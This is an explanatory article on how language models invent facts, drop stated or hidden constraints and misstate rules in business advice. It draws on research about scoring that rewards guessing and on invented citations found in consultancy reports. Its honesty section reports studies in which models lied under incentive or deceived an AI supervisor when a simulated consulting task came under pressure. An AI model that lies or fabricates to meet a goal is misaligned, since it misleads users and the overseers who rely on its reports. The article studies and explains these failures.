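# Hallucinations and Omitted Constraints in Business Advice from Language Models

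## What goes wrong when a language model advises a business

A language model is a computer system trained to continue text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people use one through a chat window to answer questions, draft documents and, increasingly, help run a business, for example by suggesting a pricing strategy, drawing up an expansion plan or explaining a tax rule. Developers build these models for general use, not for one profession. Their advice is often good, but it can contain invented facts, leave out a condition that makes the plan unworkable, or get the law wrong, and still be just as well written.

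Many businesses already use AI for strategy. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses a Census Bureau survey of employers, found that about 18% of US firms use AI and that 45% of those, or roughly one firm in twelve overall, use it for strategy and business development. The survey counts AI of every kind, and only about a tenth of the businesses approached, some 117,000, replied. In June 2026, 18% of British businesses with ten or more employees used language models specifically, according to the ONS, the UK's official statistics office. Most smaller British firms that use AI rely on generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, according to *AI adoption and workforce change in SMEs* (2026), which draws on a British Chambers of Commerce survey. These figures don't measure how often businesses act on the advice.

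### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes all the text so far (the user's question, plus whatever part of the answer already exists) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. A two-page business plan takes a thousand or more such rounds. In symbols, the probability of a whole answer w₁…wₙ to a question q is the product of the steps:

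P(w₁…wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁…wₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. Developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which gives a chat assistant its helpful, well-organised manner. Many current products also have the model write out intermediate reasoning or search the web before it answers, but it still produces the answer token by token.

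Nothing in this word-by-word loop requires a claim to be true. The likely continuation of "the capital of France is" is correct because a great deal of text has "Paris" after those words. In ordinary business prose, "According to a 2025 study by the" is followed by the name of an institute and, soon after, a percentage. A model can supply both whether or not such a study exists, because each word is probable given the words before it.

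Language models have far more training evidence for fluent writing than for particular facts. A model learns grammar, tone and the shape of a consultant's memo from every page of its training text, while a particular fact about the wholesale bread trade in one town may appear on one page or none. The statistics of training also help to explain why a model guesses at such a fact instead of indicating uncertainty. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of the research (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), likewise traces factual errors to models that favour coherence and fluency over correctness. It adds that older, cruder models often produced obvious nonsense, which made their errors easy to spot, whereas modern models still make some of those errors without the nonsense.

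### A bakery asks for a plan

In this invented example, a bakery with six staff and one oven sells bread and custard tarts over the counter. The oven already runs at full capacity. The owner types these facts into a chatbot and asks for a plan to add wholesale deliveries to nearby cafés and shops.

The answer runs to three tidy pages. It opens with demand, citing a 2025 market study in which 64% of independent cafés wanted a local bakery supplier. No such study exists. Next comes a schedule that rises from 80 to 400 extra items a day over three months, with a price list, a staff rota and a route for a rented van, and without a word on when the oven would bake them. The van is an ordinary one, although the tarts have to stay cold. At the end the owner reads that packaged goods sold through other shops need no allergen label from the baker, because labelling is the shop's job. (Suppose that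 in this bakery's country the law puts that duty on the baker.)

The study is a *hallucination*, a plausible statement by a model that is false or that the cited source does not support. More specifically, it is a *fabricated citation*, a reference to a source that does not exist or to a real source with false details attached. The 64% figure might still be close to the truth, but the owner has no reason to think so.

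In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that every use of the word "hallucination" depends on three choices, which researchers often leave unstated: a reference world that fixes what is true, the part of that world available to the model, and a policy for which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. In their example, a model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked about his address, replies that he is fictional. This answer is wrong according to the passage but correct about the real world.

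A business needs answers that are accurate both about the world and about the documents it supplies. The bakery's study is a hallucination when checked against the world. If the owner had pasted in last year's accounts and the answer had misstated their flour bill, that would be a hallucination against a supplied document. Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition here than is common. They label each claim true, false or unknown, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. Many researchers also count additions that a source neither supports nor contradicts, and this broader definition seems safer for business documents. An owner who wants a summary of a lease is badly served if the summary includes a notice period that the lease never mentions, even if that period is common elsewhere.

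Overlooking the full oven is another kind of failure. A *constraint* is a condition that a plan must meet to be workable or lawful, such as a budget, a capacity limit or a permit. The full oven is a *stated constraint*, because the owner wrote it into the request. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) formally describes how an answer can miss a constraint. It splits the request q into a set of short requirements, C(q). The model should answer from that set, but in practice it may answer as if from a different set, Ĉ(q), in which a requirement is missing or altered. The bakery's plan would be a decent reply to an owner with a spare oven. Every factual sentence in the schedule could be true, so a line-by-line fact-check would not catch the problem. Mentioning the oven in the introduction would not help if the plan still scheduled the 400 items, because a constraint has to change the plan itself.

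Hao and colleagues call this "intent hallucination", and Alansari and Luqman also count ignored instructions as hallucination. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases. If a model has a correct picture of the situation, they call dropping part of the goal an instruction-following error and choosing a poor course of action a planning error. The narrower usage is more helpful for business advice because the remedies differ. A library of reliable documents can expose an invented study, but it cannot fix a plan that leaves out the oven.

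Refrigerated transport is a *hidden constraint*. Nobody stated it, but it follows from the goal (selling custard tarts across town) and ordinary knowledge (custard spoils). A reviewer needs the same knowledge to notice the omission, because comparing the answer with the request will not reveal it when neither mentions cooling. The category needs a limit, since every plan leaves out requirements that no sensible adviser would list, such as a licensed driver and open roads. A practical limit is to count only omissions that leave the plan, as written, unworkable or unlawful.

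In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for misleading output from language models. All 50 test for false content, but only nine test for omission. They explain that testing for omission requires someone to specify what the answer should have said. A few experimenters now do this for hidden constraints, using questions about everyday errands.

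The allergen advice is a *misread rule*: a law, tax rule or regulation that the model states wrongly, applies to the wrong case or fails to mention. This category overlaps somewhat with the others, since a wrongly stated rule is also false about the world, and an unmentioned rule works much like a hidden constraint. Rules still deserve their own category because, unlike most business advice, they can be checked against an official text, and because the right answer may vary by jurisdiction and change from year to year.

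### Honest error and deception

None of this means that the model lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lies from honest errors by comparing what a model states with what it "believes", meaning the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else. A model that repeats a false belief makes an honest error. It lies when it states something that differs from its belief in order to make someone accept the statement as true.

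Ren and colleagues tested whether 30 models would lie by giving them prompts with an incentive to misstate a fact, then asking about the same fact neutrally several times. Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of cases. In a wider comparison, models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest. The test covers only explicit falsehoods, so it would not detect an omitted constraint, such as a missing oven.

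Someone could try a rough version of this test on the bakery's market study by asking a few times, in a fresh conversation, whether the study exists. If the model keeps answering yes, that suggests an honest error. If it answers no every time, the plan contradicted the model's own belief, and deception becomes a real possibility. If the answers vary, the model has no settled belief about whether the study exists, and Ren and colleagues would not count the claim as a lie.

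Shi and colleagues use "deception" more broadly, for any output that systematically produces false beliefs, whatever the cause, so even an innocent hallucination counts as "behavioural deception". They reserve "strategic deception" for output that a model selects because misleading someone serves an objective. Their example is a claim that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. A model might produce this claim out of ignorance, from a trained habit of agreeing with the user, or to serve a goal such as keeping the user engaged, and the wording would be the same in each case.

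Business work can supply the pressure that makes the strategic kind more likely. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, had models work through 14 connected consulting tasks for a simulated startup while an AI supervisor judged the results and sent feedback. Random events made honesty costly. In a mild one, part of the customer survey data goes missing; in the severe version all the primary research is gone, and the analysis is still due. An automated auditor then read the whole history. Across 11 models, the amount of deception depended on the model and rose with the pressure. A market study invented under those conditions would look exactly like the bakery's. (The auditor worked from the written record, however, so it could judge conduct but had no direct view of what a model internally represented as true.)

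The owner loses the same money whether the model made an innocent error or misled strategically, but the cause matters to whoever has to fix the model. Shi and colleagues expect better training signals to help with innocent errors, while strategically misleading advice calls for limits on a model's objectives and ways to detect when they diverge from the user's. The bakery's chat contains no visible incentive to mislead, so an innocent error is more likely there.

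### Why the errors are hard to notice

A programmer who gets bad code from a model can often run it and watch it fail. Parts of the bakery's answer can be checked in a similar way, since anyone can search for the study or look up the labelling law. But the plan as a whole can't be checked against a known right answer. Several plans might work, and the bakery will try only one, so nobody will learn how the others would have turned out. The results also come late. If the cafés cancel in month four, the owner can blame the price, the driver or a slow season, and may never trace the problem back to the model's advice.

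Which errors the owner catches depends on what the owner already knows. The owner is most likely to notice the error about the oven, because they use it every morning. A baker would probably also notice the problem with the warm van, though an investor reading the same plan might not. The owner is most likely to miss the problem with the allergen rule, since people ask chatbots about rules like this because they don't know them.

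Trust makes people even less likely to check AI advice. IT Brief UK's *Sole traders turn to AI for tax advice as rules change* (2026) describes a Starling Bank survey of 1,000 British sole traders, in which 20% said they regularly used AI for tax and accounting support and 88% said they trusted AI advice. The bank's survey is not independent, and people can trust a source and still check it. Checking also becomes less likely as models improve, because a reader who has found nothing wrong in twenty answers has less reason to examine the next one. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific assessment, reports that hallucinations "have become less common".

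Developers can reduce these errors in several ways. *Retrieval* means fetching documents for the model to answer from. *Abstention* means responding "I don't know" instead of giving an answer. *Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the claims rated as 80% certain are true.

Retrieval, abstention and calibration each address only part of the bakery's problem. Retrieval, as Liu and colleagues point out, gives the model more information, so it suits facts found in documents, such as the labelling law, although the model may still misinterpret them. With abstention, the model would have told the owner that it knew of no study of local demand instead of giving a false figure. Good calibration would at least have attached a low confidence to the 64%. The request already mentioned the oven, which had no time to bake 400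 more items a day, and neither a document nor an admission of doubt would have changed that.

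## Why language models guess instead of saying they do not know

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an influential explanation of why models guess, as the bakery's chatbot did with its 64%. They argue that the first stage of training makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and that the tests developers rely on afterwards reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, worked at Georgia Tech.

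"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example in which DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birth and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

Developers call the first stage of training, next-token prediction, *pretraining*, and the model it produces a *base model*. Some base models repeat falsehoods from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will produce errors even if every statement in that text is true.

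The proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a finished statement is valid, a task called the Is-It-Valid problem. Writing is in a sense harder, because a model that writes only valid statements must in effect already separate them from invalid ones. A model that has any trouble telling the two apart will therefore make errors when it writes.

To make this exact, take a large set of plausible statements and split it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. The base model assigns each statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it places on E, or how often it would write something false. Now build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. Use the model itself as the judge: if it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of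 possible errors, count that as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as "error". Write err_iiv for the share of items on which this verdict is wrong. Then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The judge can fail in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, the model was giving that statement a sizeable probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true one, the model was giving the truth too little probability, and the remainder has to go somewhere. Most of it lands on false statements, because there are so many more of them. (The factor of two comes from the even split of the test.)

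A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid replies to wrong ones, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. If the judge gets 10% of the test items wrong, the model's error rate must be at least 19% minus δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model assigns to all the statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

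Calibration leads a base model to make errors when it lacks information. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by giving every date equal probability, but the software still picks a date. Pretraining gives the model no rule for when to withhold an answer. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but pretraining would not produce it because it would be very bad at predicting text.

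### Facts that appear only once

The bound is informative only where valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, illustrates the difference with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs given enough labelled examples, but it can't learn to predict a pet's birthday from photographs, however many it is given.

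For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

The link comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of the world a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear in the log only once. Turing's estimate is that the next sighting has about a 20% chance of being a species not yet in the log. In the same way, many one-off facts in the training text imply many facts that the text never mentioned at all, and on those a calibrated base model can only guess. Writing s for the share of one-off facts, N for the number of training examples and m for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the theorem states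 that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion examples the third term is about half a percentage point, so for birthdays the bound stays close to s.

The theorem applies to some business facts better than others, because it assumes that the right answer is random, with no pattern to infer it from. The exact percentage in one trade survey fits that assumption much better than the size of a local bread market, which a model could estimate from the population.

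Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, point out that a book or article usually appears many times, on its author's web page, in CVs and in other works' reference lists. The theory that models err on facts that appear only once in training would therefore predict few errors about references, yet models are notorious for inventing them, including in reports by large consultancies. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. They suggest that the cause is how models store what they learn, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a plain database.

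Better models can fix some of these errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, partly because it processes text in multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. But reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

### Tests that reward a guess

*Post-training*, the training that follows pretraining, removes many falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. In principle, it could also teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't do so reliably because of the leaderboards used to rank models.

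Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average, while an abstention scores zero. Even a birthday picked at random scores 1/365 on average, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including tests of programming, mathematics and graduate-level science. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its marking scheme may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

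In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking them by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When they added a line telling the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. The model had the same knowledge both times, so the instruction alone accounts for the extra errors.

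The proposed remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. A test sets a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t) points. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1−t) is greater than (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering improves the expected score only if the model's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

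Suppose the bakery's owner asks how much nearby cafés spend on bread and pastries in a year. The model's best figure is £4 million, and it has a 60% chance of being close enough for the owner to count it as right. Under ordinary grading the guess is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = +0.6, so the model should state the figure. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the same guess is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Now it should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2; the 2026 version has 3.)

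| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

A confidence threshold of 0.75 suits an owner if a wrong figure would do three times as much harm as a right one would do good. The harm may be greater if the owner is using the figure to decide whether to lease a van. Ordinary guessing is fine for a figure that only fills a line in a first draft.

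The model can also give a range, which is better than not answering. Suppose it is 85% confident that the market lies between £2 million and £8 million. Under the same penalty, that answer has an expected score of 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = +0.4, and the owner can check whether the plan would work if the market were only £2 million. Kalai and colleagues call the general aim *behavioural calibration*: the model should give the most useful answer in which its confidence is at least t. It doesn't have to state a probability, and a tester can check its behaviour by raising t and measuring how the number of errors changes.

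### Stating the penalty in the question

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether this kind of scoring, which they call an *open rubric*, would favour a safeguard that ordinary grading discourages. With this safeguard, a model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The researchers tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

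Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, for example, so a developer tracking accuracy would have dropped the safeguard. With the rubric stated and a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

Stating the penalty helped a little even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. An owner who writes "only answer if you are 75% sure" into a request can therefore expect fewer guesses, but the remaining answers may still be less than 75% likely to be right.

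The experiment shows which scoring rule would favor the safeguard. It is weaker evidence that scoreboards caused the guessing, or that developers would train differently if the scoreboards changed. Those claims rest on an argument about incentives, which is plausible because developers do choose between versions of a model by their scores. But nobody has tested it by rerunning a model's development with different scoreboards.

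### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The 2025 paper argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that used a database of known answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), introduced the bound based on facts seen once, and its title could easily mislead readers into concluding that the problem has no cure.

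The reply is correct, but no business would pay for a plan from that system. Other theorists, whom Kalai and colleagues cite, have shown that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. Developers can reduce falsehoods by accepting less coverage, for example by having the model abstain. The proofs don't establish how much coverage they would have to give up in practice, which is an empirical question.

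Even a larger model with better search tools would sometimes need to abstain because, according to OpenAI, some questions have no available answer. Questions about the bakery's market may be among them if nobody has surveyed it. Retrieval reduces hallucination, but when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. Longer answers are also harder to get entirely right. Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains one falsehood, and a plan with 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be true, has a 67% chance of containing none.

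### Whether users would accept more abstention

A model can also abstain too much. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how broadly and deeply models know particular subjects, found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions. The test also shows why developers might want some of this caution. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models, each gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated on 30% of questions, compared with 59% for Gemma. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model declines and tells the user where to find reliable information. For the bakery, the model could name a trade association that surveys cafés.

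*Why AI keeps making up facts*, a commentary from the United Nations University, describes the threshold as a way for companies to adjust the balance between helpfulness and accuracy. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the right choice varies. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing an expansion of an acronym does much less harm than giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so scoring without a stated threshold is closer to everyday use.

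Their experiments and *KGHaluBench* tested models, not customers, so they don't show whether people would keep using a chatbot that often declines to answer. There is some reason to doubt it, because an owner who gets a figure from one product and "I don't know" from another sees the benefit of the figure at once and may never discover if it is false.

Developers can get a model to abstain from answering in several ways. The overview in *I-CALM* (2026), a study of incentives for abstaining, lists reinforcement learning (training by reward), special tokens that stand for "I don't know", and outside controls that withhold risky answers while the model is running.

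### Hallucination rates in late 2026

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set 6,000 difficult questions with short, exact answers, covering 42 topics in six domains, two of which are business and law. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. The models get no search tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A separate model then grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Two formulas follow:

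Net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score uses a penalty of 1, so it matches a threshold of 0.5. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. In November 2025 GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. This means it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of the whole test. Only three of the 36 models tested then had a net score above zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

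Rates still varied widely in mid-2026. In June, the arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quoted the benchmark's rates as 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for the open model GLM-5.2. The lowest rate in an earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' table was 17%.

By November, a Google model that was then unreleased had a hallucination rate of about 4%, according to Voss (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. Voss called this the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Net scores from this version and the earlier one are not comparable. The change should matter less for hallucination rates, because they already exclude the questions a model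 gets right.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between the two means it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right. So the most knowledgeable model on the list still usually guesses when it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Carbon got at least 45% of the questions right and answered 4.2% of the rest wrongly, so it was wrong on at most 2.3% of the whole test.

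Whether Fable or Carbon is safer to ask depends on how much harm an error does. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Fable scores 67, the highest of any model. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would give Fable 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while Carbon would score at least +24. Both models might answer differently if the instructions stated the higher penalty. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, so a low rate doesn't require a large model. This fits OpenAI's remark that a model with little knowledge can find it easier to recognise its limits.

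Small differences between the best rates deserve caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate for its Astra model that was also 4.2%, then changed it shortly afterwards. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and set-up. That variation is as large as a 4% rate itself.

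Kalai and colleagues wanted the main scoreboards to change, and some have. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its headline index and removed a well-known general-knowledge test. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has also used a net score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

The published results for business and law rank models but don't give an error rate. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was the most reliable model on business questions and Claude 4.1 Opus on legal ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5, the two most accurate models overall, led in neither domain. The current domain chart adjusts scores within each domain, so an owner still can't use it to see how often a model gets a business question wrong, and it has no separate domain for finance. Artificial Analysis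 also runs a legal test, developed with the legal AI company Harvey, of 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. The test checks each piece of work against the documents supplied with the task, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement.

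## Invented sources in reports by Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture

In 2025 and 2026, readers found invented sources, like the bakery's market study, in reports from Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the "Big Four" accounting and consulting groups, and from Accenture, another large consultancy. Governments had paid for two of the reports. The firms differ widely in what they have acknowledged about AI's part in the errors. The most complete record comes from Australia.

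### The Deloitte review in Australia

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the software that automatically penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. A document that the Department of Finance released describes the job as checking the system's code against legislation and policy.

Deloitte's 237-page report was dated 4 July 2025. Press accounts say the department published it that month, but the department's own statement, quoted by the news site Region, gives 14 August. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague, the constitutional lawyer Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that the book had to be an AI hallucination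 or "the world's best kept secret". He then found up to 20 errors, including nonexistent reports under the names of real experts.

The report also included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Rudge thought this was worse than the invented books, because the report was in effect an audit of legal compliance and it misstated the law to the government that relied on it.

According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), Rudge alerted the press, and the *Australian Financial Review* broke the story in late August. After a meeting on 5 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations wrote to Deloitte that the errors risked undermining the report's "substance and credibility". Deloitte did not tell the department at first that AI tools used on the citations had probably contributed to the errors, but the letter records that the firm had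 since confirmed this.

A corrected version went online on 3 October without the false quotation and the references to nonexistent works. Accounting Times reported that it disclosed Deloitte's use of tools licensed and hosted by the department and built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The stated purpose of the tools was to deal with "traceability and documentation gaps", according to a newspaper article copied in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025).

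Deloitte gave up its final instalment. CFO Dive reported a refund of over A$97,000, and the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) gives the exact sum as A$97,587, or 22% of the contract. On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised in writing and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The corrected version needed another correction, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records as an update on 3 February 2026.

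### Canada, the Gulf and Africa

Deloitte Canada had a similar problem with a 526-page report on health care staffing, for which the province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid just under $1.6 million. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that the Independent, a local news outlet, found citations to papers that don't exist. One citation listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, with six co-authors, only three of whom she had ever worked with. Deloitte Canada said that AI did not write the report, and that staff used AI selectively "to support a small number of research citations".

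In late 2025, EY Canada published a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, tried to follow all 27 references and found that 16 were hallucinated, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026). Raconteur adds that another four may not exist online. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* also points out that the report gives $200 billion as the value of all loyalty points in the world on one page and as the value of only the unused ones on another, citing a different invented source each time.

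In reports by PwC's Middle East firm, the claims attached to references were a bigger problem than the references themselves. The PwC instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covers four reports from 2024 to 2026 and identifies only four fake citations. One report promotes a PwC product called Citizen Pulse and lists Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia as users, but none of the cited pages mentions the product. GPTZero found little sign that it exists, although PwC Australia once ran surveys under that name. Another report puts the number of charging points in China at 13 million and cites the International Energy Agency, whose figure for public charging points is 3.58 million. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times verified the findings.

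Fake citations in papers by Accenture researchers were reported in November 2026. Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) traces the 31 to three papers. Accenture published only one of them, on African agriculture, in which 15 of the 89 citations were flagged. Its researchers had posted the other two on a public archive. The agriculture paper cites a study for the claim that AI detected a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1% accuracy, but according to GPTZero, that study was about cocoa in Africa.

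### KPMG's 45 citations

KPMG's *Total Experience*, published in October 2025, covers customer service and "agentic AI", meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One section presents short case studies from different countries, with 45 citations in total. The KPMG instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* lists a verdict on every citation in two tables, so readers can recount the verdicts themselves.

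The first table shows whether each cited source exists as described. Five citations pass, although three of those have a wrong author or year. Another 28 seem to point to a real source but alter its details. For instance, one citation changes the title of an article from "Igloo Tech Solutions Launched to Modernize SEA Insurance Operations" to "Digital Acceleration in Insurance" and lists Igloo, the company in the story, as its author. The last 12 are too vague to match with any source.

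In the second table, an expert at GPTZero judged whether each source supports the claim that cites it, leaving out the 12 vague ones. Combining the two tables gives this:

| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly | Does not | Not classified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Real source, altered details | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| Too vague to match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
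| All | 12 | 7 | 14 | 12 | 45 |

Of the 33 classified claims, 12 (36%) have full support. A few of the verdicts are debatable. The expert marked a claim about Mercedes-Benz as partly supported because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, but that has no bearing on whether the source supports the claim. Another claim failed because its footnote seems to come two paragraphs late, which could be a typing error. Counting both as supported would raise the total to 14 of 33, still less than half.

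A real source can also be cited for a false claim, as in KPMG's description of Verbund, an Austrian electricity company. According to KPMG, Verbund was using AI agents for real-time analysis as part of an "energy-as-a-service ecosystem", with weather forecasts, smart appliances and electric cars. The closest match for the citation is a press release about Verbund's venture capital unit investing in Qurrent, a Swedish startup that is developing AI to manage energy for commercial and industrial customers. KPMG described Verbund as a user of the technology instead of an investor, and described a system for households instead of industry. The press release doesn't mention AI agents.

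KPMG wrote that JR East, a Japanese railway company, used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption, and cited a 2019 document titled "AI in Mobility-as-a-Service Applications". The likely source is a press release headed "JR East Joins MaaS Alliance", which came out about five years before companies could buy AI agents and doesn't mention AI.

An unsupported claim can still be true, and JR East may well use AI agents today. The Financial Times therefore asked some of the organisations about KPMG's claims. Swissinfo republished the story as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. In it, the bank UBS calls the claims about it "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways called the claim about it "not accurate", Transport for London called the one about it "misleading", and NHS Greater Manchester said the claim about it didn't really match its press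 release. All four claims are among the 14 that GPTZero had marked as unsupported.

### A request for examples of "agentic AI"

GPTZero suspects that someone at KPMG asked an AI research tool to find companies using agentic AI in each market, and that the tool named companies whether or not its sources supported the claim. Such a request assumes that each market has an example. A tool asked for one from Austria can find a genuine press release about an Austrian utility and AI, then summarise it as a case of agentic AI to match the request. The accurate answer may be that it found no example, but models often guess instead of abstaining.

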